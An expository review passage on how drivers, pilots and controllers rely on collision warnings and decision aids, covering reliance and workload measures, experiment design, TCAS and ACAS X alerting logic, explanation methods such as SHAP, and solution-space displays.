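# Reliance on AI in traffic collision prediction and cockpit decision support

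## What does it mean to rely on a collision warning or a cockpit recommendation, and how is it measured?

Traffic collision prediction software uses the positions and speeds of vehicles or aircraft to work out whether two of them will come too close. Cockpit decision support software collects information relevant to a choice, such as weather, fuel and runway length, and often ranks the options. Some of this software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and some learns from data, but with nearly all of it a human operator (a driver, a pilot or an air traffic controller) stays responsible for the result. Safety therefore depends on the operator as well as the software. For example, a driver might ignore a correct alarm and crash, or can cause an accident by braking hard in dense traffic after a false one.

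The time people have to respond to a warning or recommendation varies widely. A forward collision warning sounds when a car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead, and the driver has perhaps a second or two to look up and brake. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory (RA), a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The pilots have seconds to begin the manoeuvre. After an engine failure, a crew has minutes to decide where to land, and a tablet can propose an airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built such an application for an experiment with 32 pilots, reported in *Beyond Recommendations*.

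The car's alarm is a warning, which signals danger without specifying a response. The tablet gives a recommendation, a course of action that the operator may accept or reject. An RA has the form of a recommendation, since the pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, but under airline procedures they are expected to obey it unless they judge that doing so would endanger the aircraft. If the driver does nothing and the car brakes on its own, that is an intervention, in which the machine acts on the controls and the operator can only let it continue or override it.

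The form reliance takes depends on how much time people have to check the advice. A crew choosing an airport can read the weather report, call the airline and ask the controller about traffic before accepting the system's top recommendation. A driver with one second to react cannot check a collision warning, so the response depends on training, habit and the false alarms of recent months. Drivers can also rely on a warning system when it is silent, for example by glancing at a phone because no alarm has sounded.

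### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude. The dominant definition of trust, from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argued that trust matters most where the automation is too complex and the circumstances too unforeseen for anyone to understand it completely, conditions that hold in most cockpits.

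Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but only loosely. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, the link between operators' trust ratings and their actions varies widely in strength, and workload and risk also affect whether they use a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add the wish to save time. A tired crew may take the first airport on a system's list without much faith in the ranking. A pilot may also think highly of a system but have no occasion to use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their stated trust differed so much from their actual use of its answers that the experimenters coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

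Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, asked 220 pilots how much they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks. Of these, 52% trusted it, 29% were neutral and 19% did not trust it. In the same survey, 73% agreed that AI can make accurate and timely decisions, so many pilots consider AI competent but do not say they trust it. The survey gave pilots no advice to act on, so these figures do not measure how often they would follow a particular recommendation.

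*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out a weakness of behavioural measures, which is that two people can make the same yes-or-no choice even if one trusts the system far more than the other. Safety ultimately depends on what the operator does, but the operator's trust helps to explain that behaviour and perhaps to predict what they will do next time.

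Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong or has left out something that matters. For example, software with no data on fire crews may recommend an airport with a long runway and clear weather, which is a poor recommendation if no fire crew is on duty there at that hour. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right. Many papers call these two failures misuse and disuse, terms that Ibrahim and colleagues trace to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation use. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which a moderate overall level of use does not guarantee. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition in which the person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts on the difference.

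### Counting the errors

An invented example shows how researchers compute the two error rates. Two pilots each make 100 decisions with the same aid, which is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10. Each decision is between two options, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| | Pilot A follows | Pilot A rejects | Pilot B follows | Pilot B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (90 cases) | 85 | 5 | 88 | 2 |
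| Aid wrong (10 cases) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The overreliance rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that a pilot accepts. It was 90% for pilot A (9 of 10) and 10% for pilot B (1 of 10). The underreliance rate is the share of the aid's right recommendations that a pilot rejects, which was about 6% for pilot A (5 of 90) and about 2% for pilot B (2 of 90). Pilot A agreed with the aid more often than pilot B (94 times against 89) but made fewer correct decisions (86 against 97). A pilot who accepted every recommendation would have an agreement rate and an overreliance rate of 100%.

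Agreement can be high even when the person ignores the aid. Suppose a third pilot never looks at the screen and, without help, gets 95% of two-way choices right. If the pilot's mistakes and the aid's mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree in about 86 cases out of 100. Raees and Papangelis found the agreement fraction in 8 of their 22 studies and note that it does not show whether the reliance was appropriate. The same is true of the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer.

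To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants therefore decided first without help, then saw the advice and decided again. This sequential design allows two finer measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those in which the person began wrong and the advice was right. If a controller starts with a mistaken plan 20 times while the aid is right, and switches 15 times, relative AI reliance is 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their first decision, out of those in which it was right and the advice was wrong. If the controller starts with a sound plan 10 times while the aid is wrong, and keeps it 4 times, relative self-reliance is 0.4. Both measures exclude cases in which the person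 and the aid made the same mistake, because the aid did not cause the person's error, whereas the simpler overreliance rate includes them.

The sequential design can improve the behaviour it is meant to record, because committing to an answer first makes people think harder about the advice that follows. It also suits only slow decisions, since a driver has no time to give a preliminary judgement between the alarm and the crash. Studies of urgent warnings therefore have to infer a warning's influence by comparing people who receive it with people who do not, or with the same people on a run without it.

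Many cockpit and control-room decisions have more than two options. Lee and See acknowledged that treating reliance as either engaging or disengaging the automation was a simplification. For numerical advice, researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A pilot who intends to turn to a heading of 100 degrees, sees a proposal of 120 and flies 115 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. This measure can be misleading when other aircraft are nearby. If a controller plans to turn an aircraft 20 degrees left and the system proposes 20 degrees right, a weight of 0.5 means the aircraft flies straight on into the conflict.

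Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection from medicine in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. They argue that accept-or-reject scores miss partial use of advice, since a wrong diagnosis from a machine may still prompt a doctor to order a useful test. Similarly, a poor airport recommendation might lead a flight crew to call the company and learn of a better airport. This is a reason not to use the score alone, but Sivaraman and colleagues do not propose abandoning it. When one choice leads to a collision, an error rate is still the most direct measure available.

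### Workload

Workload is the mental effort a task requires. An aid can produce good decisions and still fail in practice if reading it takes attention the pilot needs for flying.

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which a research group at NASA's Ames Research Center created for aviation. After the task, the person rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. In the version printed in *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, each scale runs from 0 to 100, and the success scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means a heavier burden. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* explains that the raw score is the average of the six ratings. In the original version, the person also compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs and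 picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. Each rating is then weighted by the number of times its scale was picked. For example, ratings of 70, 20, 80, 30, 60 and 40, in the order listed above, give a raw score of 50. If the person picked mental demand four times, physical demand never, time pressure five times, success twice, effort three times and frustration once, the weighted score is 64. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

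Masi, Amprimo and colleagues (2023), in *Stress and Workload Assessment in Aviation*, reviewed 48 studies of pilots, 35 in simulators and 13 in real flight. Most of the studies that asked pilots to rate themselves used the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Its main limitation is that pilots complete it after the task, so a single score covers the whole run and doesn't show a ten-second spike at the moment of an alarm. Answers also reflect the pilot's mood beforehand and the wish to look capable in front of others. To capture brief changes, some researchers ask for a quick rating during the flight, for instance through a keyboard, but this gives the pilot another small task.

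Body signals can be measured without interrupting the pilot. Some studies compute a workload index from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Others record heartbeat, breathing or skin conductance. Of the 35 simulator studies in the review by Masi and colleagues, 30 used measurements of this kind. They run continuously and do not depend on the pilot being honest, but they are hard to interpret because stress, physical exertion and individual differences also affect the signals. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with greater trust in automation, and that researchers also read it as a sign of lower mental load. A drop after a new display appears could therefore mean that the display made the work easier, or that the operator relaxed because the machine seemed to be handling the task. Researchers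 usually address this problem by combining methods, as 23 of the 35 simulator studies did.

Researchers can also estimate workload by giving participants a second task, such as responding to a tone or solving small sums, while they fly or drive. Slow or missed answers suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. This method needs no sensors, but the second task adds to the workload, and some people neglect it while others neglect the flying. Operators who trust a system also tend to respond faster on the second task, possibly because they have stopped checking the system's advice. Fast responses are therefore a good sign only if a separate measure of reliance shows that participants still catch mistakes planted in the main task.

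### Understanding, and the feeling of it

In this field, an explanation is information shown to the operator about why a warning, recommendation or intervention arose. It should improve understandability, which is how well the operator can say why the system acted and predict what it will do next. Asking people whether they understand is easier than testing them, but the two methods often give different results.

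In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) measured both how well people thought they understood a model and how well they could predict its output. They showed people without technical training a table of loan applications with a model's prediction of default for each, and coloured every cell by how far that fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Participants rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale at several stages. Among 107 online participants, the average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 once the colours appeared. They then answered eight test questions, predicting the model's output for new applicants or picking the applicant with the highest or lowest predicted risk. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their average self-rating hardly changed while they answered, and fell to 3.64 only when they saw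 their results. A second group of 40, supervised by a moderator, got 2.85 questions right on average. Over the whole procedure, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group lowered their self-rating.

These results come from laypeople working with loans, and a captain with years on one type of aircraft should do better. But the same mechanism could operate in a cockpit, where a pilot who has seen a reason for each of several recommendations may feel able to predict the next one without knowing how the reasons interact. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a case of the opposite mismatch, in which a transparent model improved people's measured understanding but left their sense of understanding about the same.

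Passing a prediction test does not guarantee good decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals with advice on whether the fat content exceeded a given level. The explanations either listed the ingredients the system had recognised or showed four similar meals. When 183 participants only had to predict the system's answer, they scored the same with both kinds of explanation and trusted the similar meals more. When other participants had to judge the food themselves, those who saw explanations trusted the ingredient lists more. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly in only 48% of cases with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals. A prediction test makes participants study the system, whereas operators doing real work focus on the task and give the explanation only the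 attention they have left.

Think-aloud records come closer to the reasoning. The participant talks while deciding, and researchers sort the transcript into patterns, such as whether a pilot starts from the recommendation or from their own plan. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, used the method with 16 doctors and pharmacists, who each screened ten prescriptions with advice that was sometimes wrong. The method can reveal why someone followed bad advice, which an error rate cannot. But the transcript misses habits that run without words, and talking may change the behaviour. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud over the meals, most preferred the similar meals, as the people in the prediction test had. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that speaking made them examine the advice more closely than they otherwise would. Think-aloud studies may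 therefore underestimate overreliance, and they are hardly usable for an emergency that lasts three seconds.

### How researchers build the experiments

In a between-subject design, each participant works with one version of the system, and researchers compare groups. In a within-subject design, each participant works with every version, usually in an order that varies from person to person so that practice does not favour one version. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation caused by large differences in skill and in how people use rating scales. For a measure such as workload, if participants' scores under two versions correlate at 0.6, a within-subject design needs about a fifth as many people in total as a between-subject design. The drawback is that a pilot who has been fooled by one bad recommendation will be wary of the next, and the same failure will not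 surprise them again. Experiments on overreliance therefore often use separate groups, even though this requires more participants.

Many experiments use no working AI. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden experimenter produces the output that participants attribute to a machine. Other researchers script the output in advance or write a formula by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for their airport rankings. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 7 of 22 studies simulated the AI. Simulation gives every participant the same advice at the same moment and lets researchers choose when the AI fails. But these failures are limited to ones the researchers thought of, and a trained model's failures may be stranger or harder to spot.

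Researchers often run experiments so that they can choose when the aid fails. An aid that errs once in a thousand decisions would need about 10,000 decisions to produce the ten errors in the table above, so researchers plant errors instead. In the meal study, the advice was wrong on 6 of 24 questions, at the same positions for everyone. Planting errors lets researchers measure overreliance in an afternoon, but participants also learn that the system fails often, which may make them more careful than operators whose equipment has worked for years. A common compromise is to let the aid perform well at first and place a single error late in the session, which leaves one informative decision per participant.

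With one decision per person, numbers become the main difficulty. Suppose that 20% of pilots would choose a bad airport without an aid, and that researchers want to know whether a recommendation raises this to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the size of each group, in which 0.35 is the average of the two rates, is

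n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 38.4

or 39 pilots per group after rounding up. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, needs about 45. Comparing four versions of a display at 39 each would take 156 pilots.

Few studies with professional pilots come near that. Zhang and colleagues had eight per group, which gives about a 12% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% with a two-sided exact test. Even if none of the eight pilots without the aid chose badly, five of the eight with it would have to do so for the difference to be statistically significant. Larger studies mostly use people who aren't professional pilots. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 studies used novices. An experiment with a handful of pilots that finds no increase in overreliance therefore doesn't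 rule out a large one. If it does find an increase, it will tend to overstate it, because only a large difference can be statistically significant in so small a sample.

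## How does a system predict a collision, and what can it show the operator of its reasoning?

The simplest way to predict a collision is to divide the distance between two vehicles by the speed at which they are closing. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. A forward collision warning sounds when that time falls below a set limit. The calculation assumes that neither car changes speed. If the car in front brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the driver behind does nothing, they collide after 2 seconds. The calculation also fails when the closing speed is near zero. Two cars travelling nose to tail at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, although they are dangerously close.

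Aircraft rarely fly along the same line, so the software must also work out how far apart they will pass. It starts from the other aircraft's relative position, r, and relative velocity, v, and assumes that both aircraft fly straight on. After a time t the relative position is r + vt, and the square of the distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². This falls and then rises, and it is smallest where its slope, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², is zero. The time of closest approach is therefore

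t* = −(r·v) ÷ |v|²

and the miss distance is |r + vt*|. A negative t* means that the aircraft are already moving apart. This closest point of approach is the most common measure for detecting conflicts in aviation, according to Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*.

Suppose another aircraft is 20 nautical miles ahead and 3 to the left, so r = (20, 3), and the two are closing at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour), so v = (−480, 0). Then r·v is −9,600 and |v|² is 230,400, so the aircraft will be closest at t* = 0.0417 hours, or 2.5 minutes from now. The other aircraft will then be 3 miles to the left. Controllers usually have to keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 miles apart, so this is a conflict. If the pilot turns right and the relative velocity becomes (−480, 60), the miss distance grows to about 5.5 miles.

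Small errors in the data matter a great deal at this range. If the estimated direction of relative motion could be off by up to 5 degrees either way, the true miss distance could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.7 miles.

### TCAS: thresholds and rules

TCAS starts from the same geometry and adds fixed limits. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic management organisation, sets out the steps. A range test checks whether the two aircraft are close, or soon will be. To deal with slow closing speeds, the software adjusts the time calculation with a safety distance called DMOD:

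modified time = (range − DMOD² ÷ range) ÷ closing speed

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the distance modification (DMOD) for a resolution advisory is 1.1 nautical miles and the time limit is 35 seconds. Two aircraft approaching head-on with a closing speed of 480 knots reach that limit when they are 4.9 nautical miles apart. If one is overtaking the other at only 20 knots, they reach it at 1.2 nautical miles. Without DMOD, the overtaking aircraft would come within about 360 metres of the other before the time fell to 35 seconds.

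When the range test passes, an altitude test checks whether the vertical distance between the aircraft is below a limit (600 to 800 feet, depending on altitude) or whether they will soon be at the same height. An RA follows only if both tests pass. The software also suppresses RAs when it has a reliable estimate that the aircraft will miss each other horizontally by more than DMOD. The 3-mile miss in the example above is therefore a conflict for a controller but would not cause an RA. Pilots usually hear "Traffic, traffic" first. This announcement uses longer time limits (48 seconds at cruising altitude) and helps them look for the other aircraft and prepare.

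To choose the instruction, the software calculates where a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would each lead. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then picks the gentlest instruction that achieves a required separation of 300 to 700 feet. It repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

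The TCAS logic depends on an assumption about how the pilot will respond. Londner and Moss (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the logic allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and then assumes a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. From level flight, a pilot who responds this way gains about 710 feet in 35 seconds. One who takes 10 seconds to react gains about 585 feet, just short of the 600 feet that TCAS requires at most cruising altitudes.

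*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes logic that people built by hand over many years. Engineers can follow each rule on paper, but the justification for some rules has been lost.

### ACAS X: probabilities and costs

The successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the designers of ACAS X produce the table. They write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond, and they assign a penalty to each bad outcome. The penalty is very large for a near collision and small for an RA, with an extra penalty for reversing or strengthening an RA. The best action in any situation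 is the one with the lowest expected penalty.

In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a resolution advisory (RA) carries a penalty of 10. If staying silent leaves a 0.5% chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 50. A climb instruction that cuts the chance to 0.02% has an expected penalty of 10 + 2 = 12, and a descend instruction that cuts it to 0.1% has one of 10 + 10 = 20, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance of a near collision under silence were only 0.05%, the expected penalty of silence would be 5 and the system would issue no RA.

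The real calculation also has to include the option of waiting and alerting later. It uses dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, when the penalty for every relative altitude is known. One step earlier, the expected penalty for each action is its own penalty plus the probability-weighted average of the penalties for the situations it could lead to. The computer records the action with the lowest expected penalty for each situation, then moves back another step. In 2012 the full calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of roughly 300 megabytes. In flight, the software estimates the situation every second and looks up the penalties in the table. It does not learn during flight, and the same inputs always give the same advice.

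When two level aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some way apart, the table delays the alert, because a few more seconds may show which will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The table contains only numbers, but an engineer can find the reason for the delay by examining the model and the costs.

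In simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. However, it issued 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, which the designers had not included in their model. These comparisons have to use simulation because real collisions are rare. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The European Union (2025) now accepts either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, on its airliners.

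Pilots see almost none of this change. According to EUROCONTROL, the displays and alerts are similar and pilots should respond in the same way. Neither system shows pilots why it advises a climb or a descent.

### Learned predictors

Some newer systems learn to predict from examples. A trajectory predictor trains on recorded tracks until its forecasts are close to where the vehicles went. It can learn patterns that a straight-line calculation misses, such as cars slowing before a bend. Its output is often a set of possible paths with probabilities, and a separate calculation works out how many of them bring two vehicles too close together. A crash-risk model turns facts such as speed, gap and weather directly into a probability, without predicting paths. Since crashes are rare, developers may train it on substitutes such as hard braking, and the accuracy of its score then depends on how closely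 hard braking is linked to crashes.

Other systems learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. The network could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left, turn it 5 degrees right or keep its heading. It lost 200 points for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the map and 2 for moving away from the target, and gained up to 200 for arriving. Like ACAS X, it chooses the action with the best expected score. But the designers of ACAS X calculate that score from a model they can inspect, while the neural network estimates it from experience and stores the result in thousands of weights that a reader can't interpret. For this reason, most techniques for explaining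 AI models target learned systems.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate predictor produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a real threat, and the system detects 99% of threats and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. In a million situations there are 100 threats, and the system catches 99 of them. It also sounds 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe situations. The chance that any given alarm is real is

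99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Designers can get closer to this by alerting later or only at higher risk, but then the system misses more threats or leaves less time to avoid them.

Many alarms in real traffic occur because the system, though working as designed, lacks information about what pilots intend to do. Kochenderfer and colleagues examined more than four years of US records and found that 51% of resolution advisories occurred when aircraft were flying under visual rules with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet. The software had no information that this separation was planned. Another 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways. In simulation, ACAS X issued 56% fewer alerts in the 500-foot encounters, but it also has no access to the pilots'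 intentions.

The operator often has information that the software lacks. A pilot may be able to see the other aircraft, or a driver may know that the car ahead is about to turn off. An explanation is useful if it helps the operator combine this information with the software's prediction, for instance by identifying which aircraft caused the alarm. It is less useful if it only restates the software's confidence level.

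### Ways of showing the reasoning

Some displays describe the traffic, so the operator can check them against a radar screen or the view outside. Others describe the model's internal workings, which the operator has no independent way to check.

| What the operator sees | Question it answers | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The threatening object and the time left | What is the danger, and how long do I have? | The traffic |
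| An uncertainty band | Where might the other vehicle be by then? | The model's forecast of the traffic |
| Feature weights | Which inputs pushed the result up or down? | The model |
| Reward decomposition | What did the system gain and give up with this choice? | The model |
| A contrastive answer | Why this action and not that one? | Either |
| A solution-space display | Which headings, speeds or routes are safe? | The traffic |

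The first of these is already common. The TCAS traffic display highlights the intruder and shows its distance, direction and relative altitude. It does not show how uncertain the prediction is. An uncertainty band adds this by drawing the range of places the other aircraft could reach. For the two aircraft in the earlier example, a single line would show a miss of 3 miles, while a band would show that the miss might be little more than 1 mile. Tuor's *Designing Explanations for AI-driven Trajectory Predictions* describes a prototype for controllers that draws the forecast as areas of higher and lower probability at successive moments. A band is only as reliable as the model that produces it. If the training data contained no aircraft turning back towards the airport, the band will not cover that turn.

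Feature weights apply to learned models. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among its inputs. It starts from a typical case, fills in the actual facts one at a time and records how much each fact changes the result. Because the change depends on the order, SHAP averages the change over every possible order. Suppose a model puts crash risk at 2% on a dry road at normal speed, 4% if the road is wet, 6% if the car is going fast and 16% if both. Wetness adds 2 points when it is filled in first and 10 when it is second, so its SHAP value is 6. Speed adds 4 or 12, so its value is 8. The two values add up to the full rise of 14 points.

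These SHAP values divide a prediction among the model's inputs, but a driver wants to know the effect of an action and might misread them as showing that. Speed accounts for 8 points of the predicted risk, yet slowing down would cut the risk by 12 points, from 16% to 4%. The values also describe only the model, so they look just as precise when the model is wrong.

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Mehmeti and colleagues calculated this for their network at every step of a flight and plotted the results as bars. The bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates were tallest while the aircraft was passing the zone, and the bar for the target was tallest afterwards. They read this as a sign that the agent shifted its priorities from safety to reaching its goal.

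There are two reasons to doubt this reading. First, the zone stayed in the same place throughout the training that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, so the network could not learn what a change in those coordinates would mean, and its sensitivity to them may be largely accidental. Second, the calculation uses only the best action's score. It shows what would make the aircraft's position more or less valuable, but a controller wants to know why the network prefers left over right, which depends on the difference between two scores. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the bars with controllers, and they describe the method as preliminary.

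Reward decomposition helps show a controller why the system prefers one action to another, because it gives each action a separate score for each goal instead of only a total. Suppose a left turn scores −2 for separation and −6 for delay, and a right turn scores −9 and −1. The totals are −8 and −10, so the system recommends left, and the separate scores show that turning left means a safer distance but more delay. A controller who knows that delay hardly matters that day can see that the recommendation still holds. Zou and colleagues cite work by Herman that applied this technique to air traffic control. The method can only show goals that the designers included. If they included no penalty for flying through a storm, none of the scores will reflect the storm.

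A contrastive answer compares the recommendation with an alternative the operator had in mind. In the earlier example, a controller might ask why the system proposes a right turn rather than a left. The system could answer that the aircraft would pass 5.5 miles apart after a right turn but 0.5 miles apart after an equal left turn, which the controller can check on the radar screen. It could also answer that its network scores the right turn higher, which is true but gives the controller nothing to check. TCAS already compares a climb with a descent before every RA, so it has the information for a contrastive answer, but a pilot with 5 seconds to react has no time to read one.

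### Solution-space displays

A solution-space display applies the closest-approach formula to each available option and marks those that lead to a conflict. In the same example, if the closing speed stays at 480 knots and the pilot can add sideways speed in either direction, any sideways speed from 202 knots to the left to 49 knots to the right produces a miss of less than 5 miles. The display colours that range red, so the controller can see that a small turn to the right is enough and that a left turn would have to be much larger.

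Zou and colleagues compare three displays that show controllers how to avoid a conflict. The Solution Space Diagram (SSD) marks unsafe combinations of speed and heading in red around the aircraft, so the controller can see which combinations are safe. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS) draws red zones on the map where the aircraft would come into conflict. The Travel Space Representation (TSR) is used for rerouting and shows where the controller can place one intermediate waypoint without causing a conflict or too much delay. A tool based on the same principle as the SSD entered service at the Maastricht control centre in 2024.

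These displays do not explain an algorithm's choices. If a system recommends a heading of 120 degrees, the SSD can show that 120 is safe, but not why the system preferred it to 110. Still, whether the heading is safe is often what an operator most needs to know before accepting it. Zou and colleagues try to bring the algorithm's reasoning closer to the display by having their planner search the same safe regions that a controller would see. The fastest version found a route in 3.69 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better.

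The red zones also depend on the position data. If a sensor reports an aircraft in the wrong place, the zones will be wrong but look just as precise. *Ecological Interface Design* (2016) found that an added display feature helped people notice sensor failures in air traffic control, especially in complex traffic. Other benefits have been harder to find. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, 16 students learned either with this kind of display or through instruction, then worked with an ordinary radar screen. The two groups performed about equally well. Those who had used the display seemed to think more critically, which delayed their actions but occasionally helped them with unfamiliar conflicts.

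### Showing the limits or giving an instruction

Several simulator studies have compared displays that show what is safe with displays that give the pilot instructions. In *Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2021) asked 12 helicopter pilots to follow a pipeline at 30 feet and 60 knots and climb over rows of trees. A head-up display, which projects symbols onto the view outside, outlined the trees in red in every run. In some runs it also showed an arrow that filled up as the helicopter neared the trees, to indicate when to climb. In others it showed a line marking the helicopter's steepest possible climb, and the pilot had to judge whether the line was still above the trees.

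Both aids used the same calculation of climb angle. At 60 knots the helicopter could climb at 19.5 degrees, but it first covered about 25 metres while the pilot reacted and another 61 while its nose came up. Its average climb angle over the designers' planning distance of 120 metres was therefore only 5.8 degrees. The arrow showed a decision calculated from this angle and obstacle data, whereas the line used no obstacle data.

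The researchers sometimes made the obstacle detector fail, so that it recognised the trees at 50 metres instead of 300. With the basic display, pilots then cleared the trees by less than the required 10 feet in 8 of 48 climbs (17%) in good visibility and 9 of 48 (19%) in poor visibility. The lowest rates were 4 of 48 (8%) with the line in good visibility and 5 of 48 (10%) with the arrow in poor visibility. The displays made no statistically significant difference to average clearance, workload or flying performance. Friesen and colleagues had expected the arrow to create a false sense of security and lead to more unsafe climbs when the detector failed, but in poor visibility pilots made fewer unsafe climbs with the arrow than with the basic display.

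The pilots' confidence changed more clearly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence with the arrow, which gave an instruction, at 6.17 in normal conditions and 4.42 when the detector failed. With the line, the ratings were 5.00 and 4.92. The drop was larger with the arrow, and the difference was statistically significant. The lower confidence in the line during normal flight came from the eight pilots with less than 1,000 hours of experience.

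NASA studied the same choice for pilots who fly unmanned aircraft from the ground and use a "detect-and-avoid" display to stay clear of other traffic. In *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016) had 16 military pilots fly with four displays, meeting six to eight other aircraft on each mission. One display showed only the traffic and the alerts. Another let pilots test a heading by rotating an arrow, which changed colour if the heading was unsafe. The other two showed all unsafe headings and altitudes as coloured bands.

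Pilots using the bands lost the required separation significantly less often, and their losses were shorter and less severe. The bands helped because they showed all at once the same information that pilots using the arrow had to search for one heading at a time. Adding moderate errors to the sensor data did not change how often pilots lost separation, although only eight pilots flew with those errors.

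In *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, pilots took the least time to carry out a manoeuvre when the display told them which one to fly, but they preferred a tool that let them propose a manoeuvre and see how safe it was. In *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*, pilots clearly preferred displays with bands to displays without them, but none of those displays proposed one specific manoeuvre.

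A more recent study found the opposite preference. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026), nine professional remote pilots watched videos of two displays, one showing bands of headings to avoid and the other a recommended route. Eight preferred the route and one had no preference. The pilots also rated the route higher for trust and competence. Because they watched the encounters without flying them, the study measured their trust in the displays but not their reliance on them.

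## How does an operator learn why the machine is steering or flying with them?

A pilot can reject a recommended route by not flying it. The choice is less clear under shared control, because the machine and the operator act on the same steering or flight controls at the same time. Some lane-keeping systems turn the wheel while the driver is holding it, and some airliners' computers limit how far a pilot can raise the nose. An operator who notices the vehicle or the controls behaving differently has to work out why, often within a second or two.

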